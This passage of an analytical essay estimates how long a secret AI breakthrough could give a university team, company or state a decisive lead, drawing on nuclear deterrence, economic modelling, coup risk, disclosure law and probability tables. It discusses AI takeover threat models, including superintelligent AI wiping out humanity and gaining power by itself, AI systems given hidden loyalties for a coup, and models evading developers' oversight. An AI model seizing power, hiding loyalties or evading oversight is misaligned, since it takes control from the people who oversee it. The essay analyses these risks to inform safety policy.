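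Byrnes doubts that the AI would have to build much first. He expects the world to have enough chips already to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, and he considers today's remote-controlled robots capable and cheap. He believes that AIs could wipe out humanity after very little preparation and then rebuild an economy by themselves. This is harder to accept than the claim about trades and chips, because the AIs would start with few robots and would have to keep power stations running and replace worn-out chips. Making chips requires machines and materials from specialist suppliers in several countries. Byrnes also mentions a slower route, in which an AI gains power while people keep building chips and robots for a few decades.

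A human ruler would have less to build, because people would still be there to run the factories. But making them obey would be difficult, and some of their governments have nuclear weapons.

### Would nuclear weapons stop it?

Luisa Rodriguez put this question to Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. They argue that no country can completely impose its will on a rival that can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike. An attacker could try to remove that ability by destroying all the rival's weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and its weapons, or shooting down its missiles.

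Submarines are especially hard to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar is of little use under water, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could use underwater speakers to play submarine sounds as decoys. AI would probably help more in finding truck-mounted missile launchers, because the United States already collects more images and other data than its analysts can examine. The defender could still hide its launchers under netting, build dummies or drive the trucks faster, none of which takes advanced technology.

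Even a first strike that was 95% effective would be a huge gamble. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could make victory meaningless. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

which leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives. To have a 95% chance of complete success, the attacker would need a 99.5% chance against each submarine. The real odds might be worse, because one flaw in the tracking method could save the whole fleet. And nobody can test such an attack beforehand. A president would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons because an AI had said that it would work.

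Winter-Levy points out that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate a surprise attack, and they didn't want another war or the blame for starting one. This is evidence of those leaders' restraint, but others might have used the same lead differently.

According to the interview's summary, hacking the command networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A fast takeoff would also give defenders less time to adapt. Winter-Levy expects the attacker to be slow too, because its armed forces would have to test the new tools, change their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without provoking the other side into striking first. But he acknowledges that AI might invent methods nobody can foresee.

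The case for deterrence is therefore strong against a state using improved versions of known weapons, and weaker against the kind of superintelligence Byrnes imagines. The case also depends on the attacker having cities to lose. An AI running on hacked computers in dozens of countries might have none, and if it gained influence slowly through money and persuasion, a nuclear response might never make sense.

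### Can a short lead make a country permanently richer?

A country could also aim to stay far richer than its rivals without conquering them. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage if the leader's early gains lead to further gains, so that the follower can't restore the balance whatever it does. His model tracks the gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower, in technology, hardware, and how widely they use AI. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so zero means they are equal.

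The leader begins with an advantage in all three for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. After that advantage has faded, and if both sides have enough hardware, two equations decide what happens:

yearly change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × use gap

yearly change in use gap = *c* × technology gap + *d* × use gap

The number *a* is negative if the follower catches up by copying. If *a* is −0.14, half of a technology gap would close in five years if nothing else affected it. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, *a* is positive and the technology gap widens by itself. The number *b* measures how much a developer learns from wide use of its AI, and *c* measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. Sytsma always makes *d* negative, because followers eventually adopt AI too.

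A lead can compound even when *a* and *d* are both negative, so long as

*b* × *c* > *a* × *d*

In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *d* are both −0.2, and *b* and *c* are 0.9. The left side, *bc*, is 0.81 and the right side, *ad*, is 0.04, so a temporary lead turns into a growing one. In another example, *a* and *d* are −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the two economies become equal again.

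A shortage of chips would usually limit how widely the leader could use its AI. The shortage would slow the leader down, but it could also protect the lead. The leader can spend its extra income on chips, run more AI, learn from the experience and earn still more, while the follower can't afford to keep up. This can happen even if the technology spreads fairly freely.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each range of results below covers both slow and fast investment. Fast investment always produced more hundredfold gaps.

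| Length of the initial advantage | Runs in which the lead fades | Runs in which the leader is 100 times richer within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining runs the gap was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold. On average, those leaders were only about 30% richer than their followers after 20 years.

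A longer lead makes the eventual gap bigger but hardly affects whether the lead fades, which depends on the feedback between technology, use and investment. If that feedback is strong enough, a three-month lead can start it, and the leader could stay ahead long after its original secret got out.

But these percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, and they aren't probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for another 80, and the feedback between technology and use accounted for the last two. Sytsma got the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that a quarter of the extra speed from automated research would stay exclusive to the leader. Nobody has measured that share, and it would be higher for a leader that kept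 more of its new ideas secret.

The process is also slow. According to Sytsma's summary of the report, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years when AI sped up its own improvement and 14.5 years when it didn't, although a few runs took only three years. A follower would have time to respond. In one test, the follower began cutting off the leader's chips and investment once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs where *a* was negative but only 12% of runs where it was positive, and the policy worked better when the follower acted earlier.

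Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. He also keeps the strength of each effect constant. If copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at some large size instead of growing forever. Being richer also doesn't guarantee that other countries will obey. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

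The model is a poor fit for a small group with a secret method, because such a group would begin ahead in technology but far behind in hardware and in the number of people using its AI. The same feedback would then help its rivals, who could learn more from running AI on a larger scale and spend more on chips.

### What happens when a rival has more chips?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of better efficiency in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More developers can reach any given level of ability, because they need less compute to get there. Every developer can also do more with the compute it already has, and those with the most compute gain the most, since they can be the first to reach new abilities.

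Only the discoverer benefits while the method is secret, but both effects work against the discoverer once it gets out. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known, so a cheap method would not keep competitors out. He also doubts that a government could contain the idea. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional.

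The rivals with the most hardware could also build more capable systems than the discoverer's. Suppose the discoverer trains its system on ten chips and a frontier company uses 100,000 for the same length of time. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, the company's 10,000-fold advantage would make its system 4.8 standard deviations more capable. That is nearly twice the distance between a skilled Go player and the best in the world in his earlier example. If training takes a couple of weeks, the discoverer could be far behind within a month of losing the secret.

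The discoverer could rent more chips before that happened. At the 2025 prices used earlier, $13 million would buy as much compute as GPT-4's training took, a thousand times what Byrnes's system needs. This would narrow the gap with the frontier companies. But chip owners might notice an unknown group suddenly wanting so many chips, and the price would rise if others started bidding.

More hardware also helps after training. Sytsma points out that better efficiency let DeepSeek catch up with American models but didn't give it as many data centres or users. A discoverer that matched the frontier companies' best model would still run far fewer copies. This would put it at a disadvantage unless its system had already used the lead to do something lasting, such as taking the opportunities Byrnes describes, or unless extra compute made little difference above a certain level of ability.

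### Taking over a state from within

Someone who wanted to take over their own country might not need to beat foreign rivals. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to help. A leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to that leader, or developers could give AI systems hidden loyalties that each generation passes on to the next.

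The danger closest to a secret lead is what Forethought calls exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials would control AI that was better than the top human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion, while nobody else had anything comparable. They could use it to develop autonomous weapons without relying on human staff, who might raise the alarm, or to hack military robots that the state already owned. They could also gain power more gradually, using the AI's advice on propaganda and weaknesses in the constitution. They might need only a small part of the armed forces, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could stop the others from intervening.

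New weapons need factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Hacking military robots works only if the armed forces already rely on them. A group that made its discovery before they did would have to depend mostly on strategy and persuasion, and nobody knows how far superhuman ability in those would get it.

Nuclear deterrence would do little to stop a coup, because a government can hardly use nuclear weapons against plotters in its own capital. If the plotters succeeded, they would control any nuclear weapons the country had. Forethought thinks that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually lead to control over the rest of the world, although other nuclear powers would then present the same difficulties as before.

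Keeping the method secret would help the plotters. Executives could restrict access to the best systems, citing security, and the fewer people who knew about the method, the fewer could object to how their leaders used it. Forethought recommends that developers share their AI's capabilities with several independent groups and have auditors inspect the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. These measures would make a coup harder but a leak more likely. In the earlier example, 10 people knew the secret and each had a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. If 20 outsiders with the same chance of leaking it also learned the secret, the chance of a year without a leak would fall from 82% to 55%.

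### Spending the lead on safety

A discoverer could also use its lead to test the system slowly before making it more powerful. Byrnes thinks that "burning" a lead like this would gain months at best, and he doesn't expect anyone to do it. Those months might also be less useful than they sound, because a brain-like system would keep learning after its tests and could work out something dangerous a few days after failing to understand it. Byrnes also expects that by the time such systems could help much with safety research, they would find it easier to invent superintelligence, so the developers would have to do the difficult thinking themselves.

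Anthropic recently gave up some of its own lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues for slowing AI development but not stopping it, because Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Amodei's explanation, quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and nearly a quarter of a six-month one.

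Anthropic's six-week delay will probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though the project thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is postponing one large training run but continuing its research. A commenter on the LessWrong post also asked whether the company had reached a natural gap between two models. The six weeks could still be valuable for improving security.

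Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. It attributes the limited delay to researchers carrying on with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. All these estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling,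 so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

A group that was alone in having a secret method could gain more from waiting. If it stopped all work on the method for six weeks, any system built with the method would arrive six weeks later, unless someone else got the idea in the meantime. The group would have to stop its small experiments too, because a method that needs as little computing power as the one Byrnes imagines might not require a large training run that could be postponed.

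Waiting would also put the secret at risk. If it has a 60% chance of surviving each year, as in the earlier example, the holder has a 6% chance of losing it during a six-week pause and a 23% chance during six months of testing. That may be acceptable if six months are enough to make the system safe. Lifland thinks that making the danger very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants the two countries to agree to slow down together. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's more hopeful view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On Lifland's view, a secret lead of ordinary length could provide time for some of the safety work but couldn't replace an agreement.

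### What would rivals notice?

Private testing leaves little for rivals to see, but most of the other uses would attract attention. Winter-Levy says in his interview with Rodriguez that rivals might never find out if a country used AI to get more out of the intelligence it already collected, but they would see it filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences and have time to respond.

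The same is true of making money. An AI could spread profitable trades over many accounts without anyone knowing that one system was behind them. But to get the economic feedback in Sytsma's model, the leader has to put its AI into wide use, so customers and competitors would see what it could do. Seizing computers or military equipment would stay secret only until the owners noticed.

Once rivals know that something is possible, they search harder for it. In the example from the start, a group finishes its system in month 12, would otherwise keep its secret until month 18, and faces a rival that needs six months to copy it. Suppose the group starts selling the system as soon as it is ready. After OpenAI announced o1, rivals took somewhere between two weeks and four months to learn the method. If they were as quick here, they would learn the group's method between the middle of month 12 and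 month 16, and the usable lead would fall from 12 months to between 6.5 and 10.

The group could sell a weakened version instead, which might look like an ordinary improvement on existing models. IBM did something similar when it published DES without explaining what its design protected against. But the group would earn less from a weaker product and learn less from its customers, and it would have to compete with companies selling their best models.

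## Does it matter whether a university team, a company or a state finds it?

Byrnes imagines a small group making the discovery outside mainstream research, but a frontier company or a government laboratory might make it. These discoverers would differ in their reasons for secrecy, their security and their resources, which affect how long the discovery stays secret, how long the system takes to build and what the discoverer could do with it.

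### A university team

PhD students need papers to find jobs, professors need them to win grants, and the credit usually goes to whoever publishes first. Joliot's group in Paris had similar worries when it refused to keep quiet about fission in 1939. Machine learning also has strong norms of openness, as Bergal observes in *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), and an organisation that becomes less open may find it harder to recruit. A company can partly make up for this with high salaries, which a university usually can't offer.

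Secrecy would hurt the team's junior members most. Cocks waited 24 years for public credit, but he had a secure job at GCHQ. A student who spends two years on secret work could leave university with nothing to show an employer without revealing the secret.

The team might also publish before it realises how valuable its idea is. On the small budgets that Gundlach and colleagues examined, even the Transformer's advantage looked modest, and a university can rarely afford to test an idea at a scale that would make its value obvious. Rivals may miss the value too. The LSTM, the design that the Transformer later replaced, appeared in a journal in 1997, but the big technology companies didn't use it widely for speech recognition and translation until the 2010s. When a paper is overlooked, its authors can be almost the only people working on the idea for years, though they're unlikely to exploit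 it if they have underrated it too. AI systems that read and test old ideas would probably shorten such a delay today.

Suppose the team recognises its discovery and tells no one, perhaps because the members think it's dangerous or want to start a company. Very few people would know, and no spy would have a reason to watch them. But the team would be poorly defended against anyone who did look. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers are more exposed in homes, shared offices and conference venues than in a controlled building. Their experts also thought that even amateurs could tamper with the open-source software that most AI research relies on. And a university team would probably use a big company's AI tools, as Buckmaster did with his unpublished mathematics.

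How fast the team could build a system depends on whether Byrnes or Greenblatt is right about the cost. Many university departments could get the ten chips in Byrnes's scenario, but none could easily raise the $200 million that Greenblatt's guess implies for a crude early version. If Greenblatt is right, the team would need a rich partner and would have to explain what the money was for. Labour could also slow the team down. Five people would need six years to do the 30 person-years of work in Byrnes's upper estimate, although he expects it to take two years at most.

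A university team that succeeded would have little power of its own, with few chips, no sales staff and no influence over a government. To use the system on a large scale, it would probably have to found a company, join one or approach a state, and any of these steps would reveal the secret to more people. The exception is the case Byrnes worries about, in which the AI itself gains power.

### Research start-ups

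A small start-up can avoid the pressure to publish, and it needs to tell few people what it has found. When Sutskever and his co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. So it doesn't have to reveal its progress through a series of commercial models. Its $3 billion would also pay for several of Greenblatt's $200 million early versions. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that the company's disadvantage in research compute is smaller than it looks, because its larger competitors use much of their compute to serve customers.

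Small companies still lose people. In the same interview, Sutskever says that Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and that he refused, but a co-founder left to join Meta. There's no public evidence that the co-founder took any secret method along. But if only 20 people know an idea, losing one senior person to a competitor is a serious risk.

A start-up with no product also has to persuade investors to keep paying. It can ask them to trust the founders' reputations, which reveals little, or show them results. Levin and Maas argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that when a laboratory suddenly seeks and attracts far more funding, it has probably found a productive way to spend it. Competitors who noticed the funding couldn't tell from it what the method was, but they might try to hire the people who knew.

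### A frontier company

Frontier companies could build the system fastest, because they already have the chips, engineers and AI models that can help with research. They would also have good commercial reasons to keep the method secret. It is less clear whether they would hide the resulting system.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve for internal use the AI systems that are best at coding and research. Twelve mentioned the danger of helping competitors, and ten the shortage of chips. One researcher thought $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using the system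 than by renting it out.

Financial pressure to release also came up in ten of the interviews. One start-up founder said that frontier companies have to raise about another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see growing revenue. Others thought that insiders would leak milestones, or that companies would boast about them. A company could get some income without revealing everything by selling a weaker model trained on the secret model's answers. Only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, so the numbers show which arguments are common among people willing to discuss the subject, not what the whole field thinks.

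A far more efficient method would weaken two of these pressures. If training cost only thousands of dollars, the company wouldn't have to sell one system to pay for the next, and serving customers might use few of its chips. The company would still fear helping competitors and want to impress investors.

Kokotajlo argues against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He guesses that companies usually announce a new ability three to nine months after they first have it. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would try to wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was safe.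 If it was, an equally small group would have enough power to be tempted to abuse it.

He used to think openness would cause a dangerous race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what is happening even if the American public doesn't. He therefore wants companies to publish what their best internal systems can do and why they believe the systems are safe, and to let at least ten thousand outside researchers test them.

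If Kokotajlo is right about spying, a company could hide its discovery from the public for a year and still have no lead over China. His argument is more convincing for a famous company, which foreign spies surely watch already, than for five unknown researchers. He also concedes that some training would be hard to hide, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers. An efficient learner wouldn't need those conversations, so it would be easier to hide than the systems he had in mind.

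A company's main weakness is its number of employees. Even if only the few dozen people Aschenbrenner had in mind know the method, some of them will change jobs. Most American frontier companies are based in California, which doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids employees to take the method with them, but a company may struggle to prove that a former employee passed on an idea that fits on a page.

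A company with the system would have money, chips and customers. But it would have to obey the law of the country where it operates, so it would be less free than a state to turn a technical lead into power over others.

### What would a company have to disclose?

Some American laws already cover AI that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover models that only employees use, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, and must address the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

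These documents would reveal little about how a system learns. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test data and are not independently checked. The law also applies to models that a company uses "extensively", but it doesn't define the word. A few officials might learn that a company had something unusual, but they wouldn't learn the method. Knowing that it existed could still be a valuable hint if the information reached a rival.

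The law might not cover a much more efficient system, because developers' duties depend on a compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, 5,000 times what Byrnes thinks his system would need. A frontier company that trained such a system could report on its other models and argue that this one didn't count.

Kwon and Casper find gaps in other rules too. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts those developed solely for scientific research. A bill in the US Congress would let regulators request a developer's code, data and weights, but they would need to know which company to ask, and they could enforce the rules only after the company released the system. According to Newsday (2026), President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the government vet the most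 advanced systems for up to a month before public release. Taking part is voluntary, and the vetting applies only to systems that a company plans to release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, applies more directly to research. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training as well as use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The accord isn't legally binding, although Trump called it morally binding.

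*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who checks whether a company monitors its models properly will learn roughly what the models can do, but may not need to know how the company trained them. The accord could therefore reveal that a company has made a breakthrough before it reveals how the breakthrough works. No university or small start-up signed the accord, so the discoverers in Byrnes's scenario would have no auditor.

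### A state

A government has the fewest reasons to reveal a discovery. It can fund the work with taxes, so it doesn't need customers or investors. It can also imprison employees who leak secrets. Its intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories already have vetted staff and secure buildings, which a company might take years to arrange.

The government would first need to employ the right person. GCHQ did, at a time when hardly anyone outside governments studied cryptography professionally. In AI, by contrast, Google researchers invented the Transformer, and companies and universities made most of the other well-known advances in language models. A state laboratory would have to compete with companies for the same people while paying them less and forbidding them to publish. Vetting for the most secret American work often takes most of a year, and the United States normally clears only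 its own citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

Spending more money might not make up for this. Levin and Maas (2020) compare research problems by their "surface area", meaning how easily many people can work on them at once. By 1942 physicists could divide the atomic bomb into separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and a huge budget then sped up the work. Ten years earlier, nobody would have known how to spend such a budget. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on advanced AI from 1983 to 1993, and Levin and Maas think the agency badly misjudged how ready the field was.

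They also consider a case much like efficient general learning, in which one final theoretical idea makes AGI possible with existing technology. The problem never divides into many parts that people can work on at once, so a crash programme has little to work on. A state with a thousand researchers would have a better chance than a university team with five, but probably not 200 times better if most of the thousand pursued the same approach.

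Once somebody had the idea, a state could spend heavily on turning it into a working system. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of America's national income, which Levin and Maas equate with roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. They thought private companies couldn't spend that much, but in 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet each invested more, much of it in data centres. A state's advantage in money has shrunk, and in Byrnes's scenario money would hardly matter anyway.

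A state laboratory is also a more obvious target for other states' spies. A secret programme may attract attention even if nobody talks. Levin and Maas expect a large one would at least cause persistent rumours. They suggest watching for a government that abruptly makes its AI policy more nationalistic or puts unexplained money into new partnerships with companies. Rivals who noticed might start their own programmes at once, reasoning that if one state thinks the goal is within reach, it probably is.

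A state that did succeed could do the most with its system. It has armed forces, police, courts and diplomats, and it can order companies to share their chips.

### When a government takes over somebody else's discovery

A state could get involved without making the discovery itself. In seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers said a government might step in if a company tried to keep a research-capable AI to itself. One scientist at a frontier company expected the FBI to raid it. Others expected more gradual measures, such as transparency rules.

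The company might choose to involve the government. In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo argues that even selfish company leaders would want to tell the White House early. If an employee revealed a project the president didn't know about, he might shut it down. He would be more likely to regard the employee as a traitor if the leaders had already asked him to help protect a dangerous technology from China. The president could also help with security and would be a powerful protector of the project.

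Governments have only patchy legal powers to take control of an idea. The United States can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. In 1978 it did this to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, but it withdrew the order within a few months, after his university protested publicly. These orders don't affect someone who never applies for a patent. US nuclear law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, but it doesn't cover learning algorithms. China's government would have an easier task, since a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support intelligence work.

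Governments can also take ideas by force. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, including an armed break-in and a military takeover. But a government can take an idea, legally or not, only if it knows the idea exists. It would probably notice a frontier company with a system far better than any other, but it might never notice a university team that kept its discovery secret.

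A government takeover would improve security, but only after the secret had existed for some time. Everyone who had learned the method would still know it, including foreign researchers who couldn't get clearance to continue, and some might resign in protest and go abroad. New officials, guards and managers would learn at least that the project existed. A government could avoid some of this disruption by secretly funding the researchers where they are. Levin and Maas think this is possible because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than nuclear physics did.

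### Working out the odds

We can compare the discoverers with rough numbers by treating the end of the secret as a random event. Let *S* be the average secrecy time, *B* the build time, *R* the rival's replication time and *N* the required lead, all in years. The usable lead reaches *N* only if the secret lasts at least *N* + *B* − *R* years. If the risk of losing the secret is the same every day, the chance of this is

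exp(−(*N* + *B* − *R*) ÷ *S*)

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The formula applies when *N* + *B* is greater than *R*. Otherwise the rival needs so long to copy the method that the discoverer is certain to get the lead, even if the secret gets out on the first day.

Suppose the discoverer takes a year to build the system, a rival takes six months to copy it, and the discoverer needs a three-month lead. The secret then has to last nine months. If it lasts a year on average, the chance of that is exp(−0.75), or 47%.

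The earlier examples help in choosing *S*. In one, 10 people each had a 2% chance per year of leaking the secret, and 30 outside groups each had a 1% chance per year of finding it. Those rates add up to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 per year, so the average secrecy time is 1/0.5, or two years.

The table compares four discoverers, each with a replication time of six months. Byrnes's view seems to require a lead of up to three months, and Lifland's a lead of up to two years.

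| Discoverer | Average secrecy time | Build time | Chance of a 3-month lead | Chance of a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University team that publishes | 3 months | 2 years | 0.1% | Practically none |
| University team that stays silent | 2.5 years | 2 years | 50% | 25% |
| Frontier company | 1 year | 1 year | 47% | 8% |
| State | 4 years | 1 year | 83% | 54% |

All the inputs are illustrative. The publishing team takes about three months to put out a paper. The silent team's five members add 0.1 a year to the 0.3 from outside groups, and the total of 0.4 a year gives an average of two and a half years. Its build time is based on an assumed 10 person-years of work, which is within Byrnes's range.

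The one-year figure for the company roughly matches how long Mansfield found that industrial secrets lasted. It also fits the leak calculation if 35 people know the method, which is close to Aschenbrenner's few dozen. Cottier estimated only six months for GPT-3, but many companies were already working towards something similar.

The four-year average assumed for the state is a little longer than GCHQ kept Cocks's method secret, and is probably too high. With 30 outside groups searching as before, the secret would last 3.3 years on average even if nobody leaked it. If leaks added 0.1 to the yearly rate at which the secret is lost, the average would fall to two and a half years, and the state's chances would drop to 74% for the short lead and 37% for the long one. If the average stayed at four years but hiring and vetting added a year to the build time in the table, the chances would be 65%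 and 42%.

Publishing cuts a university team's chance of a three-month lead from 50% to 0.1%. Among discoverers who stay silent, that chance ranges from 47% to 83%, so publication affects a short lead more than the type of institution does. A silent university team has a better chance than the frontier company because so few people know about the method, but this assumes that five people can afford to build it. If it needs a $200 million cluster, there is no obvious limit on how long the team might take to build it.

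A government takeover is an intermediate case. Suppose a state takes over the company's project after six months, adds another six months to the build time and from then on provides security good enough to keep the secret for an average of four years. The chance of a two-year lead rises from 8% to 32%. The chance of a three-month lead rises only from 47% to 50%, because the delay offsets most of the benefit of better security.

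If five auditors learned the method itself, and each was as likely to leak it as an employee, the company's chances would fall only from 47% to 44% and from 8% to 6%. Auditors who learned only what the system could do would pose less risk to the method, although a rumour from one of them might prompt rivals to search for it.

### Which of the numbers matters most?

The answer depends on how long a lead the discoverer needs. The next table changes one input at a time for the frontier company.

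| Change | Chance of a 3-month lead | Chance of a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 8% |
| The secret lasts twice as long on average | 69% | 29% |
| The company builds 6 months faster, or the rival copies 6 months slower | 78% | 14% |
| The required lead is half as long | 54% | 22% |

If the company needs the secret to last only three months after the system is ready, it spends most of the secret period building the system, so building faster helps most. If it needs two years, most of the period comes afterward, so better secrecy helps more.

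Experts also disagree more about the required lead than about any other input. Their estimates run from days to decades, while estimates of how long a given discoverer could keep the secret might differ by a factor of ten. If a large state needed the six years that Christiano's more gradual takeoff implies, its chance of keeping the secret long enough would be 20%, even with the generous secrecy time in the table. A company's chance would be about one in 700. So assumptions about takeoff speed can change the result more than which of the silent discoverers finds the method.

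AI researchers who search for the same idea would reduce the silent university team's chance of a three-month lead more than the company's. If they raised each outside group's yearly chance of finding the idea from 1% to 3%, as in the earlier example, the team's chance would fall from 50% to 17%, and the company's from 47% to 30%. The team's chance would fall further because outside groups account for three-quarters of its original risk, compared with about 30% of the company's.

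### When the inputs depend on each other

The formula treats the inputs as separate, but a group that hires more people to build faster also has more people who might talk. Suppose the work takes 10 person-years, the group can divide it perfectly, and the leak and rediscovery rates are the same as before.

| People who know the method | Build time | Average secrecy time | Chance of a 3-month lead | Chance of a 2-year lead |
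|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 69% | 29% |
| 20 | 6 months | 1.4 years | 84% | 25% |
| 40 | 3 months | 11 months | 100% | 15% |

A group that needs only a short lead should hire as many people as can usefully help. With 40 people, it finishes three months before a rival could, even if the secret gets out immediately. A group that needs a two-year lead does best with about ten people, because beyond that the added risk of a leak outweighs the time saved. Real research is harder to divide, especially if Levin and Maas are right that a single theoretical idea leaves little work to share out. If extra people can't speed up the work, each one only makes a leak more likely.

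The risk is also probably low while the system does nothing impressive and much higher once people have seen it work. Suppose the frontier company keeps its secret for a year on average while it is building, then launches a product, and rivals then take three months on average to learn the method, about as fast as they learned OpenAI's method after o1. The chance of a two-year lead falls from 8% to 0.1%. The chance of a three-month lead stays at 47%, because the launch comes in month 12 and the secret needs to last only nine months. If it leaks after that, rivals still need long enough to copy the system that the lead lasts three months. So a company that needs only a short lead could sell its system as soon as it was ready, but one that needs two years would have to do without the income.

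The required lead also depends on who makes the discovery, although the tables use the same two targets for everyone. By the earlier calculation from Christiano's figures, if productivity doubles every year, a large state would need to be about 19 months ahead to match the rest of the world, and a billion-dollar firm would need to be about 13 years ahead. With the secrecy and build times in the first table, the state would have a 59% chance of a long enough lead, and the firm would have about one chance in a million. This difference would mostly disappear in Byrnes's scenario, because a superintelligence that can gain power by itself doesn't need to start with a country's resources.
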